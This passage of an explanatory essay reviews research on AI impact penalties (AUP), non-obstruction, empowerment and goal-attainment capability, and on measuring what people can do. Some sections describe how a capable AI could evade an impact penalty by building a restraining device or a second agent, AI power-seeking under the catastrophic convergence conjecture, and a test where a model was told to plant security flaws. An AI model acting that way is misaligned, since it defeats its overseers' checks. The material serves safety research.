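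A rough calculation shows why the number of goals can be so small. If an action puts half of all states permanently out of reach, a random goal's highest-scoring state has an even chance of being among them. With five independent goals, there is a 31 in 32 chance that at least one goal's best state is lost, however many states there are. The resulting penalty may be small, because the goal's next-best state may score nearly as well, but a higher λ can make up for that. Narrow losses are more likely to be missed. If an action removes only one state in a hundred, the best states for all five goals remain reachable about 95% of the time. Losing one kiln could easily be that narrow a loss and still matter a great deal to a potter.

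In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Turner said that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for the result. Looking for one led him to a set of theorems about power, by which he means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The theorems show that in certain kinds of environment, the best way to pursue most goals involves keeping many options open. In such environments, an action that closes off many options tends to reduce attainable utility for most goals at once, including randomly chosen ones.

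### One learned goal in a larger world

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from gridworlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which do not affect the reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a game with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted.

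No agent could learn to pursue a list of billions of arbitrary numbers, so the researchers derived the auxiliary goal from the agent's own experience. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, while a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number from which it could roughly reconstruct the view. That number was the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could do at this goal. In the last 3.9 million steps, it learned its real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

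The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

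Avoiding side effects didn't reduce the agent's reward on three of the four tasks, although earlier researchers had speculated that it must. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty also helped the agent to learn. A cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting value, prevented more side effects on two of the tasks in which little moved by itself. But the agent earned less reward under this penalty, and usually earned none on the task with the random yellow cells.

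Some of the findings remain unexplained. More auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one. When the penalty weight λ was set well above its default, the agent stopped moving. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training. They also expected the penalty to handle distant effects poorly, because such effects may not change what the agent itself can do.

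### What came after

These experiments date from a time when many researchers expected advanced AI to come from agents trained in simulated worlds. Turner's hopes for AUP had narrowed by 2021. He said on the AXRP podcast that even a perfect way to limit an AI's impact would leave its owners competing to raise the limit, and that adding a penalty to the reward doesn't ensure that the trained system will pursue that reward. In 2024 he wrote that the uses he had once proposed looked quaint, since AI had learned from human language rather than in simulated worlds.

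Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the formula to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They identify three limits of the original: the designer has to compute attainable utilities, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will misbehave. In their version, a strong model proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. Weaker models, called overseers, score the same actions on matters such as honesty or harm. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

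It also adjusts λ while in use:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the loss observed after the latest action, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (a full violation). The designer chooses the target rate α and the step size η. If both are 0.1, each full violation raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one action in ten is a full violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can exceed α only by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, even if an adversary picks the situations. The proof requires a default action that is always harmless, and overseers whose scores distinguish it from every other action.

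They tested the method on text adventure games in which people had labeled the choices for ethical violations. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produced violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% when the model ignored its overseers. At the 15% target, the model earned about as much reward as it did without oversight. The method also stayed close to its targets in a programming test where the stronger model was sometimes told to plant security flaws.

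This solves much of the problem of choosing λ, provided that someone can observe the losses soon after they occur. It doesn't suit rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati say, because the system learns from violations that have already happened. Competing owners could choose a loose α as easily as a low λ. The overseers' scores also need not reflect what anyone is able to do. A designer could add an overseer that scores Ben's access to the machines, but she would first need to know how to score it.

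### What the penalty leaves out

In the workshop, "reassign" takes the kiln from Ben but leaves the robot able to run every machine. With the same four auxiliary goals as before, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{4}\big(|1-1|+|1-1|+|1-1|+|1-1|\big)=0$$

No value of λ changes this, because the robot's penalty is λ/4 for wrecking the kiln and zero for barring Ben from it, even though he can't fire a pot in either case.

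Adding "Ben fires a pot" to the auxiliary goals only partly solves the problem. If the reassignment is permanent, the robot can no longer achieve this goal, so its attainable utility for the goal drops from 1 to 0 and it is penalized. But suppose the robot can restore Ben's access at any time, and Ben would use the kiln if asked. Then its attainable utility stays at 1, because attainable utility depends on what the robot could do if it pursued the goal. The robot therefore avoids the penalty even if it never restores Ben's access. Relative reachability has the same problem, since the robot can still reach every state in which Ben has access.

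Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Turner why AUP measures what the robot can do, since the loss that matters when a robot breaks a vase is that its owner can no longer put the vase on her table. Turner replied that it is hard to say what actions are open to a human, and that he didn't know how to solve the problems this raises. He also said the robot's abilities might serve as a substitute, because if people can still correct the robot, and it can still do the right thing once corrected, they can't have lost too much. He added that the robot's abilities don't always match its owner's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute. Filan suggested that AUP therefore works better the more correctable the AI is, and Turner agreed.

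If the robot obeys Ben, its ability to restore his access is almost as good for him as having access, but if it obeys only Ana, its undiminished abilities are no use to him.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner had another reason to think that limiting an AI's own abilities would protect other people. His catastrophic convergence conjecture holds that when the best way to pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests is catastrophic, this is usually because gaining power helps the AI achieve the goal. A catastrophe here means something that destroys many agents' ability to get what they want, as an asteroid strike would. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could use up the land, energy and metal that people depend on without any ill will toward them. If the conjecture is right, an AI with no incentive to gain power has little incentive to cause a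 catastrophe, and its designers can remove the incentive to gain power without knowing what anybody values.

The conjecture is that people who keep control of the future can still make it go reasonably well for themselves, and that an AI would realistically take that control away only to pursue its own goal better. Turner excluded AIs that want to harm people as an end in itself, and he acknowledged that an AI could cause a disaster by accident, for example by mismanaging a power grid.

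In a workshop with different rules, AUP could protect Ben even though its formula doesn't mention him. Suppose Ben holds the only key to the kiln, so the robot can't use the kiln unless it takes the key from him. Taking it would raise the robot's attainable utility for the kiln from 0 to 1. Because AUP penalizes gains, it would impose a penalty of λ/4, and Ben would keep his kiln.

"Reassign" doesn't fit this pattern. The robot gains no ability and has no use for any. It takes the kiln from Ben because the same action gives Ana the saw. The conjecture concerns catastrophes and allows exceptions, so this case doesn't refute it, but the conjecture doesn't help Ben. An AI can move abilities from one person to another without changing its own power. A landlord's AI that screens tenants or an employer's AI that assigns shifts could do this to thousands of people.

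Even in the cases the conjecture does cover, a very capable AI might get around the penalty. It could build a device to hold it back whenever it pursued an auxiliary goal, so its measured abilities stayed level while its real power grew. Turner proposed measuring the AI's ability to pursue its main goal, because the AI couldn't cripple that ability without defeating its own purpose. Stuart Armstrong objected that the AI could still build a second agent to restrain it on a suitable schedule and pursue the goal on its behalf. By 2021 Turner doubted that a penalty on a maximizing agent could cleanly prevent it from seeking power.

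### Tea and coffee

AUP assumes that an AI answers to one person or group, which researchers call its principal. In 2021 Turner sketched a version for several principals. In his example, one principal wants tea and the other wants coffee. The AI starts by making one cup of each per step. It can switch to two coffees per step, or two teas, but it can never switch back.

Suppose the principals agree to have the AI maximize a weighted sum, with weight θ on coffee and 1 − θ on tea. If θ is 0.6, staying put is worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 per step and switching to coffee is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The AI therefore switches, and it can never make tea again. Unless the weights are equal, it will give up the ability to make one of the drinks.

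That may be a mistake if the principals could make another deal later. Suppose the tea drinker might come across a gem that is worthless to her but worth 1,000 cups to the coffee drinker. If the AI has waited, she can trade the gem for control of the AI and get all the tea she wants. If the AI has already switched to coffee, she has nothing to gain from the trade, so the coffee drinker doesn't get the gem.

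Turner proposed that the AI should act as though the principals will renegotiate, by adding a term for how well it could still serve each of them. He supported this with the case that he, Saxena and Tadepalli published in 2022, of an assistant that has a probability p of learning its true goal at each step. For the two drinks, and apart from a constant factor, their formula becomes

$$\theta u_c(s)+(1-\theta)u_t(s)+\frac{p}{1-p}\Big[\theta V_c(s)+(1-\theta)V_t(s)\Big]$$

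with future steps discounted by (1 − p)γ. Here u<sub>c</sub> and u<sub>t</sub> are the cups of coffee and tea per step, and V<sub>c</sub> and V<sub>t</sub> are the discounted totals the AI could make from state s if it were told to make only that drink.

With γ at 0.9, p at 0.1 and θ still at 0.6, both totals are 19 in the starting state. After the switch to coffee, the totals are 20 for coffee and 0 for tea. Staying scores 1 + 19/9, or about 3.1, and switching scores 1.2 + 12/9, or about 2.5, so the AI keeps both options open. Turner called the proposal a first attempt and noted that being unsure of the right goal isn't obviously the same as serving a compromise between two people.

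He also listed problems it leaves open. An AI's ability to serve its principals doesn't help them if they can no longer correct it. And when there are several agents, one agent's ability to make tea doesn't mean it will let another make tea. This second problem applies to Ben even if he and Ana are equal principals. The robot can fire a pot for him both before and after "reassign", so the extra term gives it no reason to let him keep using the kiln. If he is only a bystander affected by the robot, and not someone it was meant to serve, the formula has no term for him.

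## Measuring what another agent is able to achieve

An AI that preserves only its own abilities can take away another agent's without counting that as a loss. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still use the object later, but a shorter agent may not be able to. To count that loss, the robot has to work out what the shorter agent would achieve if they tried, even if they have no plans to.

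Researchers have proposed at least four measures of what another agent is able to achieve. All four detect the loss of Ben's kiln, but they need different information and fail in different situations.

### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed comparing what a person can achieve with an AI switched on and with it switched off. He calls the AI non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on makes none of them less attainable for her. Applying the test requires the set of goals, the AI's policy, and an account of how the person would pursue each goal. The condition is

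$$V_g(\text{on})\ \ge\ V_g(\text{off})\qquad\text{for every goal } g \text{ in the set}$$

where V<sub>g</sub> is the expected score for goal g if the person pursued it in her own way while the AI followed its policy. The answer is a plain yes or no.

A workshop robot that reassigns the machines fails this test. With the robot off, Ben can use the kiln if he tries, so his value for that goal is 1. With the robot on, his value is 0. None of Ana's goals becomes less attainable, so the robot obstructs Ben but not Ana.

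The test also closes the loophole AUP leaves for a robot that could restore Ben's access but never does. Ben's value for the kiln is still 0, because the test uses the robot's actual policy. If the robot would restore his access whenever he asked, Ben could pursue the kiln by asking, and his value would return to 1.

Some kinds of manipulation count as obstruction too. In Turner's example, a person asks an AI which shoes to buy and ends up with blue ones no matter what she wanted beforehand, so the AI has obstructed most of the preferences she might have had. But the test takes each goal as given, so it would not detect an AI that gradually changed which shoes she wanted.

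A rule that no goal may suffer at all is very strict. One critic imagined a person who doesn't yet know which of two goals is hers. Her current plan suits one of them but serves the other only 40% as well. The AI could tell her about a plan that is 99% as good for the first goal and far better for the second, but the rule would forbid this because she would then do slightly worse at the first. Turner suggested allowing a small margin, for example by requiring the AI to preserve 98% of what she could have achieved without it.

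Comparing an AI's effects with what would happen if it were off can also give the wrong result. If some other AI would soon have killed everyone, an AI that kills them itself makes no goal less attainable, so it passes the test. Turner's answer was to picture people pursuing their goals by their own efforts for a limited time, such as a month. He used the test to explain that people want AI they can correct because such an AI usually leaves a wide range of goals open to them. He didn't intend an AI to run the test, since nobody can write down what a person would do for every goal.

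### Keeping other agents' goals within reach

Klassen and colleagues developed a measure that a computer can calculate, though only in a simplified world. They work in classical planning, where a list of true-or-false facts describes the world and every action has known effects. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their robot also receives a list H of pairs, each consisting of another agent and a goal that the agent can reach at the start. Each pair has a weight w, and the score of the robot's plan π is

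$$\text{score}(\pi)=\sum_{(g,i)\in H} w(g,i)\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{agent } i \text{ cannot reach } g \text{ after } \pi\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false, so the score adds up the weights of the goals that the plan puts out of reach. Among the plans that accomplish its own task, the robot picks one with the lowest score. The weights can stand for how likely the other agent is to pursue each goal, or for how much it matters to keep the goal within reach even if the agent will probably never pursue it.

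In one example, a robot truck driving to a factory leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If every weight is 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and a plan that cleans the right ones scores only 1.

After that better plan, the raccoon can still get to the fountain, but not by the path it would have taken before. Klassen and colleagues therefore define another score that counts the other agents' existing plans that no longer work. The same truck plan scores 2 on this count. The difference matters for agents that are bad at finding new plans, because an agent that can't find the new path can't reach the fountain in practice.

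The researchers tested their methods on twelve planning problems. Ordinary planning, which ignored the other agents, left all their listed goals reachable in seven of the problems but ruined at least two of their plans in every one. Planning to protect goals left all of them reachable in eleven problems and blocked one goal in the truck problem. A cruder method, designed to change as few facts about the world as possible, reduced the number of unrequested changes in the truck problem from 17 to 13 but left all three animal goals blocked. Counting changes is therefore a poor substitute for checking what others can still do. However, planning to protect goals needs far more computation, taking 38 seconds on the truck problem compared with half a second for ordinary planning.

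In the workshop, H would contain the bench and the kiln for each person. Reassigning scores 1 because Ben loses the kiln, while doing nothing scores 0. Ana's two new machines don't affect the score, since she couldn't use them at the start. But if the robot's own task were to get Ana to the saw, and reassigning were the only way to do that, the robot would reassign no matter how much weight the designer gave to Ben's kiln.

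The score is also all or nothing, so it doesn't change when a goal becomes much harder but stays possible. An agent counts as able to reach a goal if any sequence of its actions leads there, so the woman at the locked gate would count as able to reach the town even though she doesn't know the combination. Klassen and colleagues also note that their robot acts first and the others act afterwards, and that it considers only what they could do next, not a series of goals over time. They add that a robot that protects the goals on its list might disrupt goals that nobody thought to include.

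### Empowerment

Empowerment needs no list of goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much influence an agent's surroundings allow it. The inputs are the actions open to the agent and the probability of each result, and the output is a number of bits:

$$\text{empowerment}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\ \mathbb{I}(A;S')$$

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that follows. 𝕀 is mutual information, which is how much an observer learns, on average, about the agent's action from seeing the new state. This amount depends on how often the agent chooses each action, so the formula uses the probabilities p(a) that maximize it. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number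 of distinguishable results.

Suppose Ana and Ben must each spend the day at one of the machines they may use. Ben can achieve two results, so he has 1 bit of empowerment. Reassigning the machines reduces his empowerment to 0 and raises Ana's from 1 bit to 2.

That seems right, but only because each result in the workshop is something a person might want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) constructed a case where most results are worthless in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In effect, a person stands in a hall with four doors and a panel of seven switches. She has three moves, and her goal is to enter one of the four rooms behind the doors. The robot can either connect the switches and lock the doors, or disconnect the switches and unlock the doors.

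| Robot's choice | Histories an observer could tell apart | Empowerment | Rooms she can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors locked | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | none |
| Doors open, switches dead | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 bits | all four |

With the switches connected, she has eight choices at each of three moves: flip one of the seven switches or wait. With the doors open, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three moves, or never enter one. A robot that maximized her empowerment would connect the switches, although she could then achieve none of her goals. Adding switches or moves widens the gap in empowerment between the two options without limit.

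The real world has far more meaningless variety than this hall. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. A robot that maximized Ben's empowerment, measured in bits, could bar him from the kiln and still raise the total by giving him a panel of light switches.

The formula also does not account for how people behave. The mixture of actions that carries the most information is usually quite random, whereas someone with a goal tends to do whatever will achieve it. The formula also gives full value to options that a person would be too confused or too badly informed to use.

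### Goal-attainment capability

Heitzig and Potham address both problems by asking how likely a person is to reach a particular goal, given how she would actually go about it. They represent a goal as the set of states in which the person has what she wants. Their measure, goal-attainment capability or C, follows a rule that applies at each state s in turn:

$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if goal } g \text{ holds in } s\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g\\[2pt] \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

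To take the average in the last line, the robot needs a model of what the person would do if she had goal g. The robot combines this model with its own policy, its expectations about other people, and the probabilities of the next states s′. The result is the discounted probability that she would reach the goal.

Suppose the woman at the gate remembers the code with probability 0.9 and gets one try. Once she is through, a bus to the town comes with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't come she goes home. With γ at 0.99, her capability to reach the town is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, after she passes the gate, and 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.792, or about 0.71, before it. If she had never seen the code and had to guess among a thousand codes, her capability before the gate would be less than 0.001. Her attainable utility there would be about 0.78 in both cases, because the best available action is to enter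 the correct digits, whether or not she knows them.

Heitzig and Potham derived most of this rule from six requirements. For example, C must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and 1 once she has reached it. Before then, it may depend only on her capabilities in the possible next states and on those states' probabilities. Other rules also meet the requirements. A designer could square the capabilities before averaging them and take the square root afterwards, which would favour gambles over steady prospects. Heitzig and Potham describe their plain average as a pragmatic choice of the simplest form.

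Since C depends on how people choose, extra options can make someone less able to get what she wants. In one of their models, a person with k options picks the one that leads to her goal with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

where a higher β means that she chooses more reliably. If β is 2, she succeeds 88% of the time with two options, 51% with eight and only 7% with a hundred. A robot that combined these capabilities into individual power with the settings Heitzig and Potham suggest would offer her six options. A robot that maximized her empowerment would keep adding more.

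Human mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B, makes a mistake in 10% of her replies, and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys her first order, her capability for the action she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again whenever she doesn't, her capability rises to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly, because the added delay and chances of a wrong reply outweigh the benefit. Heitzig and Potham point out that an empowerment maximizer would have no reason to ask, since its measure ignores human error.

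### How attainment relates to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect C to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the average number of bits an observer learns about a person's actual goal by watching what happens, if the observer knows her possible goals and considers them equally likely. With four possible goals, its maximum is 2 bits. It reaches this maximum in the hall with open doors, because the person enters the room she wanted. It is 0 when the doors are locked, because nothing changes whichever door she tries.

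They proved that four quantities always come in the same order:

$$\text{floor set by attainment}\ \le\ \text{goal revelation}\ \le\ \text{information in her actions}\ \le\ \text{empowerment}$$

The floor follows from how often people succeed. Suppose each history of events satisfies at most one of the possible goals. If people usually attain the goal they pursue, an observer can usually guess that goal correctly from what happened. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a limit on the observer's error rate into a minimum number of bits that the history reveals about the goal. With two goals, each attained 90% of the time, the floor is 0.53 bits. It rises with individual power and reaches the maximum possible revelation when every goal is certain to be attained.

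The next step holds because a person's goal affects the world only through her actions. Events therefore can't contain more information about her goal than they contain about her actions. Empowerment is the most information events could contain about her actions under any way of behaving, so it is at least as much as they contain when she pursues her goals.

High capability therefore guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation, and goal revelation guarantees at least as much empowerment. Neither guarantee holds in reverse. The hall was a case of high empowerment with no goal revelation. Goal revelation can also be high when capability is low. Suppose a person using an interface has one of two possible goals. The interface achieves her goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way whichever goal she has, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the connections so that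 pursuing either goal brings about the other, an observer who knows about the swap can still identify her goal just as often. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but her success rate falls from 90% to zero.

It is as though Ana got the press whenever she went for the saw, and vice versa. A robot that maximized goal revelation would have no reason to fix this. But C would fall from 0.9 to 0 for both goals, because it depends on whether the person attains the goal she is pursuing.

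Both cases are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could choose among eight actions, each leading to five possible outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was also a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to bring about the one she wanted.

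The four quantities came in the predicted order in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. With five equally likely goals, an observer could have learned up to 2.32 bits. Most of the shortfall came from the randomness of the outcomes, and only 0.14 bits came from different goals calling for the same action.

The measures often ranked the states differently. Going by the rank correlation that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report, empowerment and goal revelation agreed on which of two states in the same environment was better about 88% of the time, and empowerment and the floor agreed about 79% of the time. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. The paper compares this to a coin flip, which slightly understates the agreement, since two random picks from 50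 states would match only 2% of the time. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

So in these environments, a robot that substituted one measure for another would usually make a decent choice. But the environments made agreement between the measures more likely, because they contained no useless switches or swapped connections and the person never made a mistake. The measures also agreed less as the number of actions and outcomes grew. A robot that searched for the highest empowerment in a rich environment would be more likely to find something like the panel of switches.

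### Asking people what they could do

Researchers who study human capabilities have struggled with the same problem for much longer. Surveys usually record what people do, so most empirical work has used these functionings as stand-ins for capabilities. For example, *Do capability and functioning differ?* (Al-Janabi, 2017) mentions research that treated whether people use their imagination as an indicator of their capability for reasoning.

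Some health economists ask people directly what they are able to do. Their best-known questionnaire for adults, ICECAP-A, is meant for judging whether treatments and services are worth their cost. It has one question for each of five areas: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. People answer each question by choosing one of four levels. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that the wording "I am able to" and "I can have" is meant to elicit capabilities. According to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, the developers found the five areas by interviewing 36 people about what mattered in their lives, then interviewed 18 more to settle which terms to use.

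Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013) asked 34 people to think aloud as they answered such questions, to find out whether they understood them (*Can capabilities be self-reported?*). Of the 170 answers, six contained an error and ten involved a visible struggle. An ordinary health questionnaire produced more errors but fewer struggles. Several people distinguished, without help, between what they could do and what they did. One said that she could be independent in many things but was probably independent in only a few, mostly by choice. The question about love and friendship caused more confusion. One man wondered whether "can have" meant that he was worthy of love, then gave up and reported how much he actually had.

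Al-Janabi later changed the questionnaire so that it asked about both capability and functioning in each area. The two were equal in 86% of 4,637 pairs of answers, and capability was higher in 12%. In the remaining 2%, people reported doing more than they were able to do, which is logically impossible. About a third of those who answered every question reported higher capability than functioning in at least one area, most often achievement.

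The matching answers could mean that functionings are good stand-ins for capabilities, but people may also have given the same answer twice because they didn't see the difference. Four broad levels can also hide small gaps, and the sample was unusual because it consisted of relatives of people who had had meningitis. The gaps that did appear were systematic. Capability varied more with education and functioning more with health, so a government that measured one instead of the other might give priority to different people.

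Questions about specific activities show more clearly where what people can do differs from what they do. *Better assessment of physical function* compared "Are you able to" with "Did you" for six activities, such as walking a block or getting out of bed. The answers were similar for all but hammering a nail, which 72% said they could do without difficulty but only 50% said they had done without difficulty. Most people get out of bed every day but seldom need to hammer a nail. What people do is good evidence of what they can do for everyday activities, but poor evidence for things they rarely attempt, as with Ben's kiln.

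Asking people has its own weaknesses. Al-Janabi and colleagues note that those who expect little from life may under-report their problems, which is the familiar worry that people adapt their wants to their circumstances. The wording doesn't always translate well either. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* reports that researchers replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness" in the Chinese version and added an explanation of what capability means. There is some evidence that the answers track real freedom. *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* found that, in a survey of 418 British adults, the scores followed people's sense of their own freedom slightly more closely than measures of health and happiness did. But each question covers a whole area of life, so Ben could lose the kiln and still truthfully report that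 he is able to be completely independent.

### What interaction logs can show

An AI that works with people every day can collect much more detailed records than a survey. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived another floor for goal revelation that a company could estimate from such logs. It uses two numbers. One is p, how often people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is q, how often what happens would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. Then

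$$\text{goal revelation}\ \ge\ p\,\big[\log_2 p-\log_2 q\big]+(1-p)\,\big[\log_2(1-p)-\log_2(1-q)\big]$$

Suppose there are four possible goals and each session satisfies one of them on average, so q is 0.25. If people attain the goal they are pursuing in 80% of sessions, the floor is 0.96 bits. If they attain it in only 25%, they do no better than chance and the floor is 0. But if the system always delivers one of the other three goals, p is 0 and the floor rises again, to 0.42 bits. Anyone monitoring a system this way should therefore check that p is greater than q.

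Unlike the floor based on individual power, this one allows a single session to satisfy several goals. Someone must still label which goal each person was pursuing and which goals the session satisfied. It also assumes people pursue all the listed goals equally often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it for monitoring but warn against using it to train the system, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

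Logs don't show what would have happened if people had pursued other goals. Ben goes to the bench every day, and his success rate is 100% both before and after the robot reassigns the machines. He never tries to use the kiln, so the logs don't show that he would now fail. A loss of capability could even raise p, because if people learn that they can't have something and stop trying for it, their failures disappear from the logs.

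To estimate Ben's capability to use the kiln, the robot would need other evidence, such as his earlier visits to the kiln or what happened when people like him tried to use it. But because conversion factors differ from person to person, someone else's success is only weak evidence that Ben would succeed.

### When the AI's model of a person is wrong

Because there is so little direct evidence, C depends heavily on the robot's model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham sketch a simple model in which a person acts partly from habit and partly by choosing better actions more often than worse ones. The person's beliefs about what others will do reflect social norms. They say that such a model should focus on giving the robot the right incentives, which is not quite the same as accurately predicting what people do.

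If the model overestimates what people can do, the robot will credit them with opportunities they can't use. Suppose the robot makes kiln access depend on a complicated booking form. Its model predicts that Ben would complete the form 95% of the time, but he would actually manage it only 20% of the time. The robot calculates that the form has reduced Ben's capability from 1 to 0.95, when the true figure is 0.2, so it has almost no reason to simplify the form.

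Optimization makes such errors more likely to matter. A robot that compares many actions will tend to favour those whose benefits its model exaggerates. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" and worry that the way designers train the world model, set its level of detail and choose the possible goals could produce convenient but inaccurate models. Non-obstruction has the same weakness. The critic who objected to its strictness also pointed out that an AI could satisfy it while arranging matters so that a highly competent person would do well but anyone who made a mistake would face disaster. Turner replied that he had offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI, not as a constraint for an AI to satisfy while it searched for a high-scoring policy.

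Underrating people is just as dangerous. If the model predicts that Ben would fire a pot successfully only 5% of the time, taking the kiln away lowers his measured capability by just 0.05, even if he is an excellent potter. The measured loss would therefore tend to be smallest for the people whose abilities the AI underestimates. The number of options the robot offers is also sensitive to such errors. In the model of choice among k options, the best number is two if β is 1, six if β is 2, and nineteen if β is 3.

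Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved their guarantees for the modelled person, so these hold for the real person only as far as the model is accurate. They suggest refining the model through interaction and putting a limit on its error. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it, so the robot would also have to ask the person. Ben could correct the mistake about the booking form, since he knows whether he can fill it in. He would be a less reliable judge of whether he could use the saw or the press, because he has never tried them.

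## Combining one person's capabilities into a single score

Goal-attainment capability gives one number per goal, so a person with many possible goals has many numbers. Some changes can be judged without combining them. When the robot reassigns the machines, Ben only loses, so on any reasonable view he has fewer options. But if the robot took away his kiln and gave him the saw, he would still have two machines, and the old and new pairs would each include a machine the other lacks. The robot would then need a rule for comparing sets of options to tell whether his had grown or shrunk.

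### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a ranking of option sets by freedom of choice that satisfies three axioms:

- Anonymity: any two sets with only one option offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they compare.

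They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, and it simply counts the options. In the workshop, anonymity means that the bench alone offers as much freedom as the saw alone. By independence, adding the kiln to both keeps them equal, so {bench, kiln} ranks equally with {saw, kiln}. The kiln alone also ranks equally with the press alone, so adding the saw to both makes {saw, kiln} rank equally with {saw, press}. Therefore {bench, kiln} ranks equally with {saw, press}, and the same swapping works for any two sets of equal size. Strict monotonicity then puts larger sets above smaller ones. It ranks {kiln, saw} above {kiln}, so by independence {bench, kiln, saw} ranks above {bench, kiln}.

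Pattanaik and Xu called the axioms plausible but the counting rule "naive", so the question is which axiom to give up. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened them to see which one matters most. If adding a second option is only required not to reduce freedom, the axioms allow just one more ranking, which treats all sets as equal. If independence also applies only to adding options, the axioms allow rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. All of these rankings still depend only on the number of options, because anonymity rules out any information about what the options are.

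Critics of counting often point to worthless options. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two menus, one with only a rotten apple and one with only a good apple. Counting ranks them equally, and anyone who disagrees has to reject anonymity.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose the workshop buys a second kiln identical to the first. By anonymity, the bench alone offers as much freedom as the old kiln alone. By independence, adding the new kiln to each keeps them equal, so a bench and a kiln offer as much freedom as two identical kilns. Someone who thinks the bench and kiln offer more has to reject independence. She will probably reject strict monotonicity too, since a second identical kiln hardly adds a choice. One fix is to count only options that differ from one another, but then somebody has to decide how much they must differ.

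Counting seems to capture what many people mean by freedom. In a survey about choosing a hospital, Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare pairs of option sets and say which set offered more freedom, which contained the best option and which was better overall. A large majority ranked freedom by the size of the set. Their judgements of which set was better overall varied much more, and the quality of the options usually mattered most. Still, over 80% at least once preferred the set with more freedom although its best option was no better, and people did so in 48% of the cases where freedom and the best option did not favour the same set. These results give some support to counting as a way for a robot to protect freedom in the everyday sense, but counting is not enough if the designer wants the robot to protect whatever makes options worth having.

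### The best option when tastes are uncertain

A set of options can be scored by its best option alone, as economists do with budget sets. Adding bad options or duplicates then doesn't raise the score, because neither improves on the best option. But this method also gives no value to any option the person doesn't choose.

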